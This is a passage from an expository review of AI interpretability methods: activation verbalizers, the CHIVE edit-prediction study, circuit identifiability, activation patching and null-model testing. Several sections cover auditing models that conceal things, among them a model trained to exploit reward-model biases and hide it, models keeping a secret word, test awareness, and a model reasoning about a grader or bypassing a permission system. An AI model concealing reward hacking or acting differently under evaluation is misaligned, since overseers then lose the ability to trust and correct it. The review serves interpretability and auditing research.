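One rival explanation is that the added direction makes the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the activation represented. A second experiment addresses this. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random direction, although the edit involved neither the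 word "odd" nor any number.

Šekrst and Geld accept these results but deny that they justify relying on the reconstruction score. In their view, editing the word makes the reconstructor produce an activation in a different region of activation space, but only the model's behaviour after steering can show what the state does. They also think the experiment doesn't settle what kind of state it is. The added direction might work like an extra instruction in the prompt, so the original activation could be a belief about rewards, a record of the system prompt or a tendency towards certain answers.

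This seems right, but the steering results are still strong evidence against a different rival hypothesis, that the descriptions have nothing to do with what the reconstructor writes into the activation. If that were true, editing "reward" to "penalty" should have worked no better than a random direction. The results are only weak evidence that the verbalizer correctly read a belief, because a direction that means "even numbers are penalised" might change the answer even at a token where the model represented nothing about rewards.

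Replacing the activation, instead of adding a direction to it, gave mixed results. In Claude Haiku 3.5, putting the reconstructed "mouse" activation at the line break consistently changed the rhyme, at the layer where other researchers had located the planning. The replacement had no effect in Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan in Opus may be stored in another layer or spread over several tokens. Both models' activations were described in the same kind of sentence, so a reader could not have told from the descriptions which replacement would change the rhyme.

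The reward example also shows how much a simple change to the prompt can reveal. Without the line about rewards, Opus always gave an odd number, which shows that the line affected its choice without any need to read activations. (The effect was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.)

Checking whether a model suspects a test is harder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the description of the activation at any of those tokens referred to a test. More than 5% of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test. Of 50 ordinary coding conversations, two counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and it rose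 or fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from awareness.

Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same ways. So these results are evidence that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but they hardly help distinguish a belief that this is a test from a response to the prompt's style. The missing evidence matters most here because nobody can observe the belief directly. Šekrst and Geld propose editing only the characterising clause. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the clause. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the clause predicts.

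### Predicting the effect of an edit

Researchers can also test explanations without steering, because an explanation of why a model did something should help people predict what it would do if the prompt were different. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Would This Change Your Answer?* to test interpretability tools on a large scale. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds strange behaviour in language models and tests possible causes by changing the prompt.

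CHIVE starts with prompts mostly from real conversations with chatbots and collects 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. An agent then proposes causes, edits the prompt to test each one, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge reviews how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

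In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called "randomNum", which takes two numbers named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first, rounds down and adds the second, so the inputs 10 and 2 give results from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The names caused the mistake, since only one response in 30 was wrong when CHIVE renamed the numbers "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code unchanged.

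Each experiment yields a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by 50 points or more and as false if it changed the rate by 15 or less, and they dropped the claims in between. The false claims are plausible, since each comes from a hypothesis the agent thought worth testing. After filtering out vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once and results that didn't repeat, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

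A second agent, the predictor, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- an activation oracle, which answered its questions about a chosen part of the conversation
- a natural language autoencoder, which described the activations at up to 32 tokens per call
- an SAE, which listed the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens, with their labels

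The tools could only read activations. If the predictor had been able to edit the prompt or steer the model, it could have run something close to the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

The scores are AUROCs, meaning the chance that the predictor gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with three different models as the predictor:

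| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool did better than reading the conversation, and two made Gemini perform clearly worse. Changing the number of tool calls or tokens shifted Opus's score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every confidence interval included zero. The result was the same for a smaller target model, for a version of it that writes out its reasoning, and for all 4,433 Gemma claims before filtering. Karvonen and colleagues also ran another model overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

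### Why the tools did not help

The predictor did use the descriptions. In one case, Gemma recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that adding a reminder that the chatbot must reply in natural language would change the recommendation. None of the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the difference between programs that can and can't generate text. The predictor took this as evidence that the reminder would have no effect, and correctly lowered its probability for the claim from 50% to 25%.

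In another case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Before using the autoencoder, the predictor had slightly favoured the right answer.

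The tools usually described the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. For each of 479 true claims, another model checked whether the autoencoder's outputs explicitly stated the cause, and found that they did for only three (0.6%). Checking every token, instead of just the ones the predictor had chosen, raised this to 1.2%.

Weaker clues were common. A judge that didn't know which claims were true found at least one supporting clue for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. For someone who hasn't read the conversation, that is a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, or 2 decibans. The predictor had read the conversation, and adding the clues to its estimates raised the AUROC by only 0.001. Given the conversation, the clues had a likelihood ratio close to 1, because the predictor already had the information in them.

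The tools also made the predictor more inclined to expect no effect. With the autoencoder, the predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. This may be partly because it treated the lack of an explicit statement of the cause as evidence against a claim. In one case, changing "Crew" to "Fans" in a headline stopped Gemma from inventing a story about charity. No description had linked the story to "Crew", and the predictor concluded that the change wouldn't matter. But the autoencoder's descriptions fail to state the cause for more than 99% of true claims, so the lack of a statement has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1 and should leave the estimate unchanged.

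Counterfactual prediction has limits as a test of explanations. A description could be accurate about a model's state and still not help predict the effect of a particular edit. Some effects may also be unpredictable without running the experiment, so nobody knows how high a perfect tool would score. But the test compares the tool with a reader of the same conversation, a comparison missing from tests that a verbalizer can pass by recovering the prompt.

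### Why researchers still use them

In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues explain why Anthropic still uses these tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Anyone who can edit the prompt and sample the model can answer CHIVE's questions without a tool, but auditors usually use the tools when they have no such check, for example when they want to know whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. The behaviour in system cards is also more complex than most of what CHIVE found, and a model may represent a plan to fool a grader more distinctly than a confusion over two names. Finally, auditors can focus on unusually specific or surprising outputs, while CHIVE measured the average benefit.

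These are good reasons to think the tools might do better in audits, but they are not evidence that they do. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, and say that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who only read the transcript. They also point out that a claim about what a model believed often implies a claim about causes. For example, the claim that a model saw its bypass of a permission system as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought the bypass was illegitimate. They recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive at most.

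Another common defence is that the tools are good at generating hypotheses, which researchers can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used descriptions for this purpose. In one, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user, with high confidence, as a Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

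Karvonen and colleagues described each of the four behaviours, without the cause, to two older Claude models that could not have read the original paper. They asked for five hypotheses and repeated the request ten times. For every behaviour, the right cause was among the first three hypotheses in at least 60% of the attempts, and it came first every time for the behaviour in which a model ignored a faulty calculation tool. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have helped the models a little. An interpretability tool could still help choose among three plausible guesses, but CHIVE found no benefit on that task.

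### Information that only the activations can give

An output counts as information from the activations alone only if neither a capable reader of the prompt and the answer nor a verbalizer relying on its own knowledge would be likely to produce it. The clearest examples come from models that researchers have fine-tuned to hide something.

In the Taboo task, a model learns a secret word and learns not to reveal it. The word appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look at the activations where the model's reply begins and flag any concept missing from the conversation. Activation oracles did well with this strategy. Suppose a tool names the secret word 50% of the time when the word is in the activations, and a reader who could only guess would name it once in a thousand tries. Naming the word then has a likelihood ratio of 500. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language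 Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. Descriptions of the difference revealed the secret word for most of the models they tried.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about reward models, the systems that score AI answers. From these it had learned that reward models share 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. An auditing agent equipped with the autoencoder could discover this without seeing any of the training data, but an SAE did not reliably help. With the autoencoder, the agent would ask for a recipe, notice the chocolate, and find descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

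A reader who saw only the request for an omelette would not write that description, so it easily meets the first requirement. Whether it meets the second is less clear, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the fine-tuned model and so had also learned about the invented biases. Li and colleagues showed that verbalizers can report facts that only they have learned. However, an autoencoder trained at a later layer did not mention reward models, even though it presumably started with the same knowledge, which suggests that the activations made some difference. Whether the description came from the activations or the verbalizer may not matter much to an auditor, since the knowledge came from the suspect model either way. But it matters a great deal to someone who claims that the model was thinking about reward models while it wrote the recipe.

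Karvonen and colleagues think this kind of success may not carry over to ordinary behaviour. Narrow fine-tuning leaves a concept in the activations that would not normally be there, so it is easy to spot. When Gemma misreads a function because of the names "max" and "min", the cause is already in the prompt, and the auditor needs to know which of the many visible features mattered.

Some cases from real audits lie in between. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, descriptions showed the model apparently reasoning about a grader when neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. The verbalizer can't have copied this from the text, but it could have inferred it, because a coding exercise with strict rules looks like something a grader will mark. Auditors often suspect such reasoning before using the tool.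 The evidence is weaker the more often the same verbalizer mentions graders on similar tasks where the model isn't reasoning about one, but nobody has a sure way to find such tasks.

Some evidence suggests that models contain useful information about their own behaviour that outsiders can't get from a transcript. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained the model Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about itself in a separate role, the observer, that shares the model's weights. On held-out tests for behaviour such as flattery and cheating, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907. Two larger models that learned from the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. The advantage of shared weights is probably smaller than that gap, since an outside model without this training scored 0.828 from the transcripts alone.

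Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CHIVE's claims and found no advantage. They trained two small models to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other, and each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The results may differ because of the tasks, the models or the amount of training. Even if the observer's advantage is real, it does not extend to tools that put activations into words. The activation oracle in the same study scored 0.796, below the outside model that only read the transcripts.

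## When several explanations fit the same measurements

An explanation is identifiable if the available measurements rule out every other candidate. In Lee and colleagues' translation example, the training sentences can't show whether the neuron represents doctors or men, so neither explanation is identifiable from those sentences alone.

Suppose two hypotheses, $H$ and $H'$, give every possible measurement the same probability. For independent measurements $m_1$ to $m_n$, the likelihood ratio is then

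$$\frac{P(m_1,\dots,m_n\mid H)}{P(m_1,\dots,m_n\mid H')}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(m_i\mid H)}{P(m_i\mid H')}=1\times\dots\times 1=1$$

If two explanations make every measurement equally likely, the final odds between them equal the starting odds, however many measurements are taken. Weak evidence does accumulate, because a hundred independent heat maps, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would together multiply the odds by about 130,000.

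When several explanations fit the same measurements, only a new kind of measurement can separate them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet.

### Two pathways to the same answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a very small example. A network takes an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy $X$, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The output therefore always equals $X$.

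A common way to test a circuit is to silence everything outside it, here by setting it to 0, and check that the network still produces the same outputs. Every circuit except the empty one passes this test. {A} passes because with B at 0 the output equals A, which equals $X$. {B} passes for the same reason, and {A, B} passes because nothing is left to silence.

Simplicity counts against {A, B}, which has an extra node, but it can't separate {A} from {B}, because swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged. Any other explanatory virtue that treats A and B alike will also produce a tie.

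Silencing one node at a time can mislead. When $X$ is 1, silencing A changes nothing because B still passes on the 1, and silencing B changes nothing because A still does. Someone who silenced each in turn might conclude that neither matters. Researchers have seen similar compensation in language models and call it the hydra effect.

The same results are informative when compared with what each circuit predicts. If {A} were the whole mechanism, silencing A would have changed the output to 0, so the unchanged output rules out {A}. Silencing B rules out {B} in the same way.

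The reverse experiment, setting a node to 1 when $X$ is 0, also separates the circuits, and this time the output changes. The table shows each circuit's predicted output and the network's actual output.

| | Normal run, X = 0 | Normal run, X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

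Setting A to 1 rules out the circuit {B}, which predicts that A has no effect, and setting B to 1 rules out {A}. This leaves {A, B}, even though simplicity counted against it.

Real measurements are noisy, so suppose the recorded output is wrong 5% of the time. When $X$ is 0 and A is set to 1, a reading of 1 has a probability of 95% under {A, B} and 5% under {B}, which is a likelihood ratio of 19, or about 13 decibans. A reading of 1 after setting B to 1 gives the same ratio for {A, B} over {A}. If the three circuits start out equally probable, normal runs leave each at one third, however many there are. One reading of 1 from each experiment raises the probability of {A, B} to 90%, and two from each raise it to 99.4%.

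Adding a new kind of measurement can rule out explanations that used to fit perfectly, but it can't make new ones fit. Ruling out explanations is easier when we know which interventions to try. In a large network, a backup pathway may work only on certain inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose it.

### Too many explanations or too many causes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* scores an explanation $e$ by its average error over a set of questions about the network:

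$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mu$ determines how much each question $q$ counts, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer, $S_e(q)$ is the explanation's answer, and $D$ measures the difference between the two answers. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest score, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore.

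Ties between explanations are likely if the researcher allows too many kinds of explanation. The paper calls this underspecification and finds it mainly in methods that predict something from activations, such as probes and SAEs. The remedy is to restrict the candidates, for example by allowing only simple probes. Ties also arise when the network contains several causes that are each enough to produce the behaviour. This is overdetermination, and it mainly affects methods that intervene on the network. Researchers then need to ask more searching questions, as in the two-pathway example.

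An autoencoder without a sparsity penalty shows how severe underspecification can be. Suppose $r$ turns an activation $x$ into a code and $q$ turns the code back into a copy of $x$. Joshi and colleagues point out that for any reversible function $a$,

$$q\big(r(x)\big)=q\big(a\big(a^{-1}(r(x))\big)\big)$$

Suppose an autoencoder has code $r(x)$, and $a$ is an invertible map. A second autoencoder with code $a^{-1}(r(x))$ can apply $a$ before decoding and produce the same reconstruction, with the same error. If the original code has one entry for speech and another for music, the new code may mix the two in every entry. A sparse autoencoder's sparsity penalty excludes many of these mixtures, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining codes match any concept.

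Better data can also help. Joshi and colleagues describe a type of SAE trained on pairs of texts that provably recovers the concepts that vary between them, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the SAE can't separate them. The neuron that could represent either doctors or men has the same problem, and new kinds of sentences would help more than any restriction on the candidates. So the two remedies don't match the two problems as neatly as the definitions suggest.

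### Counting the explanations of small networks

Even tiny trained networks can be far more ambiguous than the two-pathway example. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and they found 85 that gave all the right answers on their own. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. They found an average of 536 such readings per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

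They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that could carry out its steps. The usual test is an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves the activations of some neurons, and inserts them while the network processes another input. If those neurons hold the algorithm's value for "at least one input is 1", the network's output should change just as the algorithm's output would if the researcher made the same change to that value. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two outputs agree. The researchers tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of assigning steps to neurons that had perfect accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

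Setting A to 1 in the two-pathway network is an interchange intervention, since A has that value whenever $X$ is 1. Interchange interventions singled out one circuit in that network but left 159 assignments here.

Some of the explanations are nearly the same. In another network of this size, one successful algorithm used the steps "at least one input is 1" and "not both", and another used "neither" and "both". The two algorithms fitted the same pair of neurons, so they are arguably one explanation with 0 and 1 swapped. Differences in where a value is held are harder to dismiss. In the same network, either of two neurons could hold the value for "at least one input is 1".

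As Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which they found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one assignment of steps to neurons, and none had exactly one circuit with exactly one reading. The circuit counts are too low because the researchers skipped the denser circuits to save time.

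They then trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits, and each could be combined with any working circuit in the earlier layers.

Perfect accuracy has a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two of the 85 XOR circuits, so it doesn't favor either one. All 85 explanations can be right if researchers claim only that each circuit is sufficient on its own. The explanations conflict when researchers call one of the circuits "the" circuit, as they often do in papers.

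Large language models may have fewer competing explanations than these toy networks because they learn many more tasks. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, perhaps because it had fewer spare neurons. However, the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates, and nobody can list all the circuits of a large model to check. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but they want anyone who claims this to show why.

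### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Some researchers had expected interventions to settle such questions. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) presents them as a way to determine how a network actually achieves its behaviour, rather than how it might. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) gave an early reason to doubt this. They studied a version of activation patching (inserting activations from one run into another) that changes the activations along only one direction.

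Their toy network has three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output, twice the second unit plus the third, equals $x$. The first unit has no connection to the output and the second is 0 for every input, so the third alone determines the output. Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher patches in the activations for 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2\times 2+1=5$.

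Patching the third unit would also have produced 5. A successful patch is therefore equally likely whether the third unit or the combined direction carries the input, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Patching the combined direction works because the first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the patch carries that difference into the second unit, which normally does nothing.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model is given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to somebody, and it should predict "Mary" as the next word. The researchers searched one layer for a direction that encoded the order of the two names. Patching along that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, although patching the entire layer increased it by 8%.

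They then removed the part of the direction that couldn't affect anything later in the network. If the direction carried the signal, this should have made little difference, but the effect fell from 47% to 13.5%. For a direction taken from where earlier work had located the signal, the effect fell only from 141% to 128%. (Above 100%, the model scores the wrong name higher on average.) The follow-up is much better evidence than the original patch because its result depends on which hypothesis is true.

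One objection is that the "real" direction depends on how we choose to describe the network. Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network, where rotating the hidden units' coordinates can make the misleading direction the faithful one. The objection is weaker for GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations of this kind still let people predict and manipulate the model. But being able to manipulate a model with a direction doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. In GPT-2, the misleading direction wasn't a strong control either. It changed the model's answer in only 4% of cases, compared with 75% for the other direction.

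### Algorithms that fit untrained networks

Looking for a single direction at least limits the search. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied what happens without that limit. They used a function called an alignment map to translate a layer's activations into new coordinates, exchanged some of these coordinates between two runs, and translated the result back into activations. They trained the map to make the network's outputs match those of a chosen algorithm. A linear map can only rotate or reflect the activation space, but a non-linear map can bend it into almost any shape.

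They prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The proof needs a few assumptions, mainly that each layer keeps all the information about the input and that suitable activations in any layer can produce any output. Roughly, the network only has to preserve the input information, because a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's intermediate value from it and then set the activations to ones that produce the required answer.

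In practice, an algorithm can fit a network perfectly even when the network can't perform the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights on the task with two names, which only the larger models had learned. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted randomly initialised models of every size perfectly. A perfect score is therefore about as likely for a network that has learned nothing as for a trained network that uses the algorithm, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.

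Linear maps were more informative. On the largest model, they came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy. But a linear map can find a value only if the network stores it linearly, and evidence is growing that networks don't always store values this way. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network itself, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task.

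The choice of map can also change the conclusion about where a network computes something. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to take two pairs of inputs and decide whether both pairs matched or neither did. Linear maps performed poorly on the third layer, which would suggest that the intermediate results were no longer there, but non-linear maps performed almost perfectly on every layer.

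This is underspecification. The obvious remedy is to restrict the map, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much to restrict it, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. Testing the map on new material is more promising. When Sutter and colleagues tested maps on names absent from the maps' training data, accuracy was low, so such a test would expose at least some of these empty fits.

### What an intervention can support

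Joshi and colleagues sort claims by the kind of evidence they need, using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If a probe can predict from one layer whether a language model will refuse a request, that supports only the claim that a pattern in the layer is associated with refusal. Something in an earlier layer might cause both the refusal and the pattern the probe detects.

If researchers change the layer's activations and the model refuses more often, they can conclude that this change increases refusals, on average, on the prompts they tried. This is useful evidence because the result would be improbable if the layer had no influence. It doesn't show that they have found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the change will work against new ways to get around refusals.

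Counterfactual claims concern what would have happened on one particular prompt, such as whether a component was necessary for a certain answer. Joshi and colleagues think such claims are largely unverifiable without more supervision, partly because they depend on what the researcher holds fixed. In the two-pathway network, when $X$ is 1, silencing A leaves the output at 1 if B runs normally, but changes it to 0 if the researcher holds B at 0. Joshi and colleagues may be too pessimistic about simple cases like this one, because researchers can rerun the network on the same prompt and test whether A is necessary under either condition, as long as they say which condition they mean.

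In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half the claims were worded in ways that could suggest more than the evidence supported. Typical examples were "encodes" and "the circuit" in reports of patching experiments. The figure depends on how strongly readers interpret such common words, and the researchers attribute the problem to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

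### One true mechanism, or a good enough one

Someone who believes that each network has one true mechanism can reply that only the evidence is ambiguous. The two-pathway example supports this view, since the network used both nodes all along and normal runs couldn't reveal that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't reject the view, but argues that anyone who wants to identify the true mechanism still needs evidence that singles it out.

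Apparent conflicts can also be smaller than they look. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right, and that their methods differed too much for the results to be compared. Until then, a reader of only one of the two studies would have had little reason to doubt it.

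Some ambiguity may be permanent. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different terms but make identical predictions. If two accounts of a network predict the same result for every possible intervention, no experiment can distinguish them, and it is hard to see what anyone would gain by choosing one.

Others reply that an explanation only has to be good enough for its purpose. Any of the three circuits is enough to predict the output of the two-pathway network on a normal run. But an engineer who wants to switch the output off needs {A, B}, because silencing one node won't do it. Joshi and colleagues likewise argue that different uses need different degrees of identification. Editing a single fact requires finding the individual feature, whereas steering a model's behaviour may require only the group of directions it belongs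 to.

They object, however, to judging explanations only by success on a test task. Such success supports wider use only if it rules out other explanations that would pass the same test but fail elsewhere. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when people rephrased the question, and SAE-based probes that failed on new kinds of data. Similarly, an engineer who accepted explanation {A} would predict every normal output correctly, and would discover the mistake only when silencing A left the output unchanged.

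## How to design a test that separates hypotheses

The engineer who trusted {A} could have caught the mistake sooner by asking in advance which measurement would come out differently if {A} were wrong. In a larger network, rival hypotheses are harder to list and their predictions are less certain, but researchers can still plan tests this way.

### From a suspicion to a ratio

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. Some of the X-rays carry a small text tag naming a hospital. Suppose a saliency map marks the tag, and the engineer begins to suspect that the network relies on it. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

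The first step is to write down the explanation and its scope. "The network uses the tag" is too vague to test, so the engineer writes that the network has learned to associate this tag with arthritis, strongly enough to change its output on many healthy knees. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state whether such a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. The engineer's claim is causal and does not cover how the network processes the tag.

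Next, the engineer lists rival hypotheses that somebody would actually believe. A colleague might say that the network judges the joint, and that the map marks the tag because white letters have sharp edges. Another colleague might say that the network recognises the scanner used at the hospital that tags its X-rays. This rival is serious because a hip fracture classifier, cited by Adebayo and colleagues, relied on the type of scanner.

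The engineer then looks for a measurement on which the hypotheses disagree. Another saliency map would probably highlight the tag under all three hypotheses. Erasing the tag from an X-ray of an arthritic knee is also a weak test, because a network that uses both the tag and the joint would still output "arthritis". A better test is to take 100 untagged X-rays of healthy knees that the network classifies correctly, paste the tag onto each, and count how many classifications change. The engineer decides beforehand that 30 or more changes will count as "many".

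To estimate how probable that result is under each hypothesis, the engineer trains 60 small networks. Twenty train on images in which the tag correlates with arthritis, 20 on images in which the scanner does, and 20 on images in which neither does, so the last group has to learn from the joint itself.

| What the network relies on | Networks in which many answers change | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
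| Tag | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Scanner | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| Joint | 1 of 20 | 5% |

The engineer runs the test on the real network only at this point. Suppose 64 answers change. This result is 9 times as likely under the tag hypothesis as under the scanner hypothesis, and 18 times as likely as under the joint hypothesis. If the three hypotheses started out equally probable, the probability of the tag rises to 86%. If few answers had changed, the tag would have become much less likely, but the likelihood ratio between the scanner and the joint would have been 0.95, so the engineer would have needed another test to separate those two.

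The final step is to report both ratios and the rival hypotheses that the test did not rule out. For example, a network that reacts to any white text in the corner of the image would also have changed its answers. Pasting a different word in the same place would test that. The network might also use both the scanner and the tag.

### A dead salmon and a random network

Training 60 networks is feasible for a small X-ray classifier but not for a large language model. It takes less compute to compare the network with altered copies of itself, called null models, that lack the claimed mechanism.

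The *Dead Salmons* paper takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis, they found places in the fish's brain whose signal significantly predicted the emotional situations. They had deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons. A scan covers many small volumes, and testing 10,000 of them at the 5% level would produce about 500 positive results by chance.

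*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with BERT, an early language model, using randomized weights. On 300 film review sentences, parts of its activations correlated with sentiment at the 5% level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance. The usual correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove those correlations. But that correction does not help when a result is far above chance but no better than the same analysis would produce on a random network.

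The paper's remedy is to choose a score $T$, such as a probe's accuracy, and run the whole analysis on the real network and on $B$ null models. The Monte Carlo p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the real network's score, $T_b$ is the score of null model $b$, and # counts the null models that score at least as high as the real network. If 3 of 100 do, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. The extra 1 on the top and bottom counts the real network as one more draw. If it were no different from the null models, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a p-value of 5% or less would be at most 5%.

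With $B$ null models, the p-value can never fall below $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 for 20 null models and 0.0099 for 100. With 20, a researcher can reach the 5% level but never the 1% level, however far the real network outscores them. This limit matters more when there are many tests, because a Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Someone probing all 12 layers of BERT at the 5% level would need a p-value below 0.0042, and so at least 239 null models.

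Different kinds of randomisation test the finding against different rivals:

| Null model | What it keeps | What a low p-value counts against |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The network's design and the input | The design and input are enough to produce the score |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the network learned about each token | The information was already in the embeddings |
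| One block of layers reset | The rest of the trained network | The finding does not depend on what that block learned |
| Activations rotated at random | Distances and angles between activations | The finding would hold for any choice of axes |
| Partly trained network | Whatever the network learned early on | Later training added nothing to the finding |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The match between activations and labels is chance |

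A random rotation is a good test of a claim about individual neurons because it mixes their activations. It is useless for testing a linear probe, which can learn the rotated directions. None of these comparisons requires retraining the large network, and several take no more compute than running it once.

### Three probes against random networks

*Dead Salmons* reports three probing experiments with 100 random networks in each. In the first, linear probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film review sentences from each layer of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. The trained model's advantage tended to grow in later layers.

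The probes in the second experiment labelled words with their parts of speech, using 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as earlier researchers had found. When the baseline changed from always guessing the most common label to random networks, only the middle layers remained significantly ahead, and by much less. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers.

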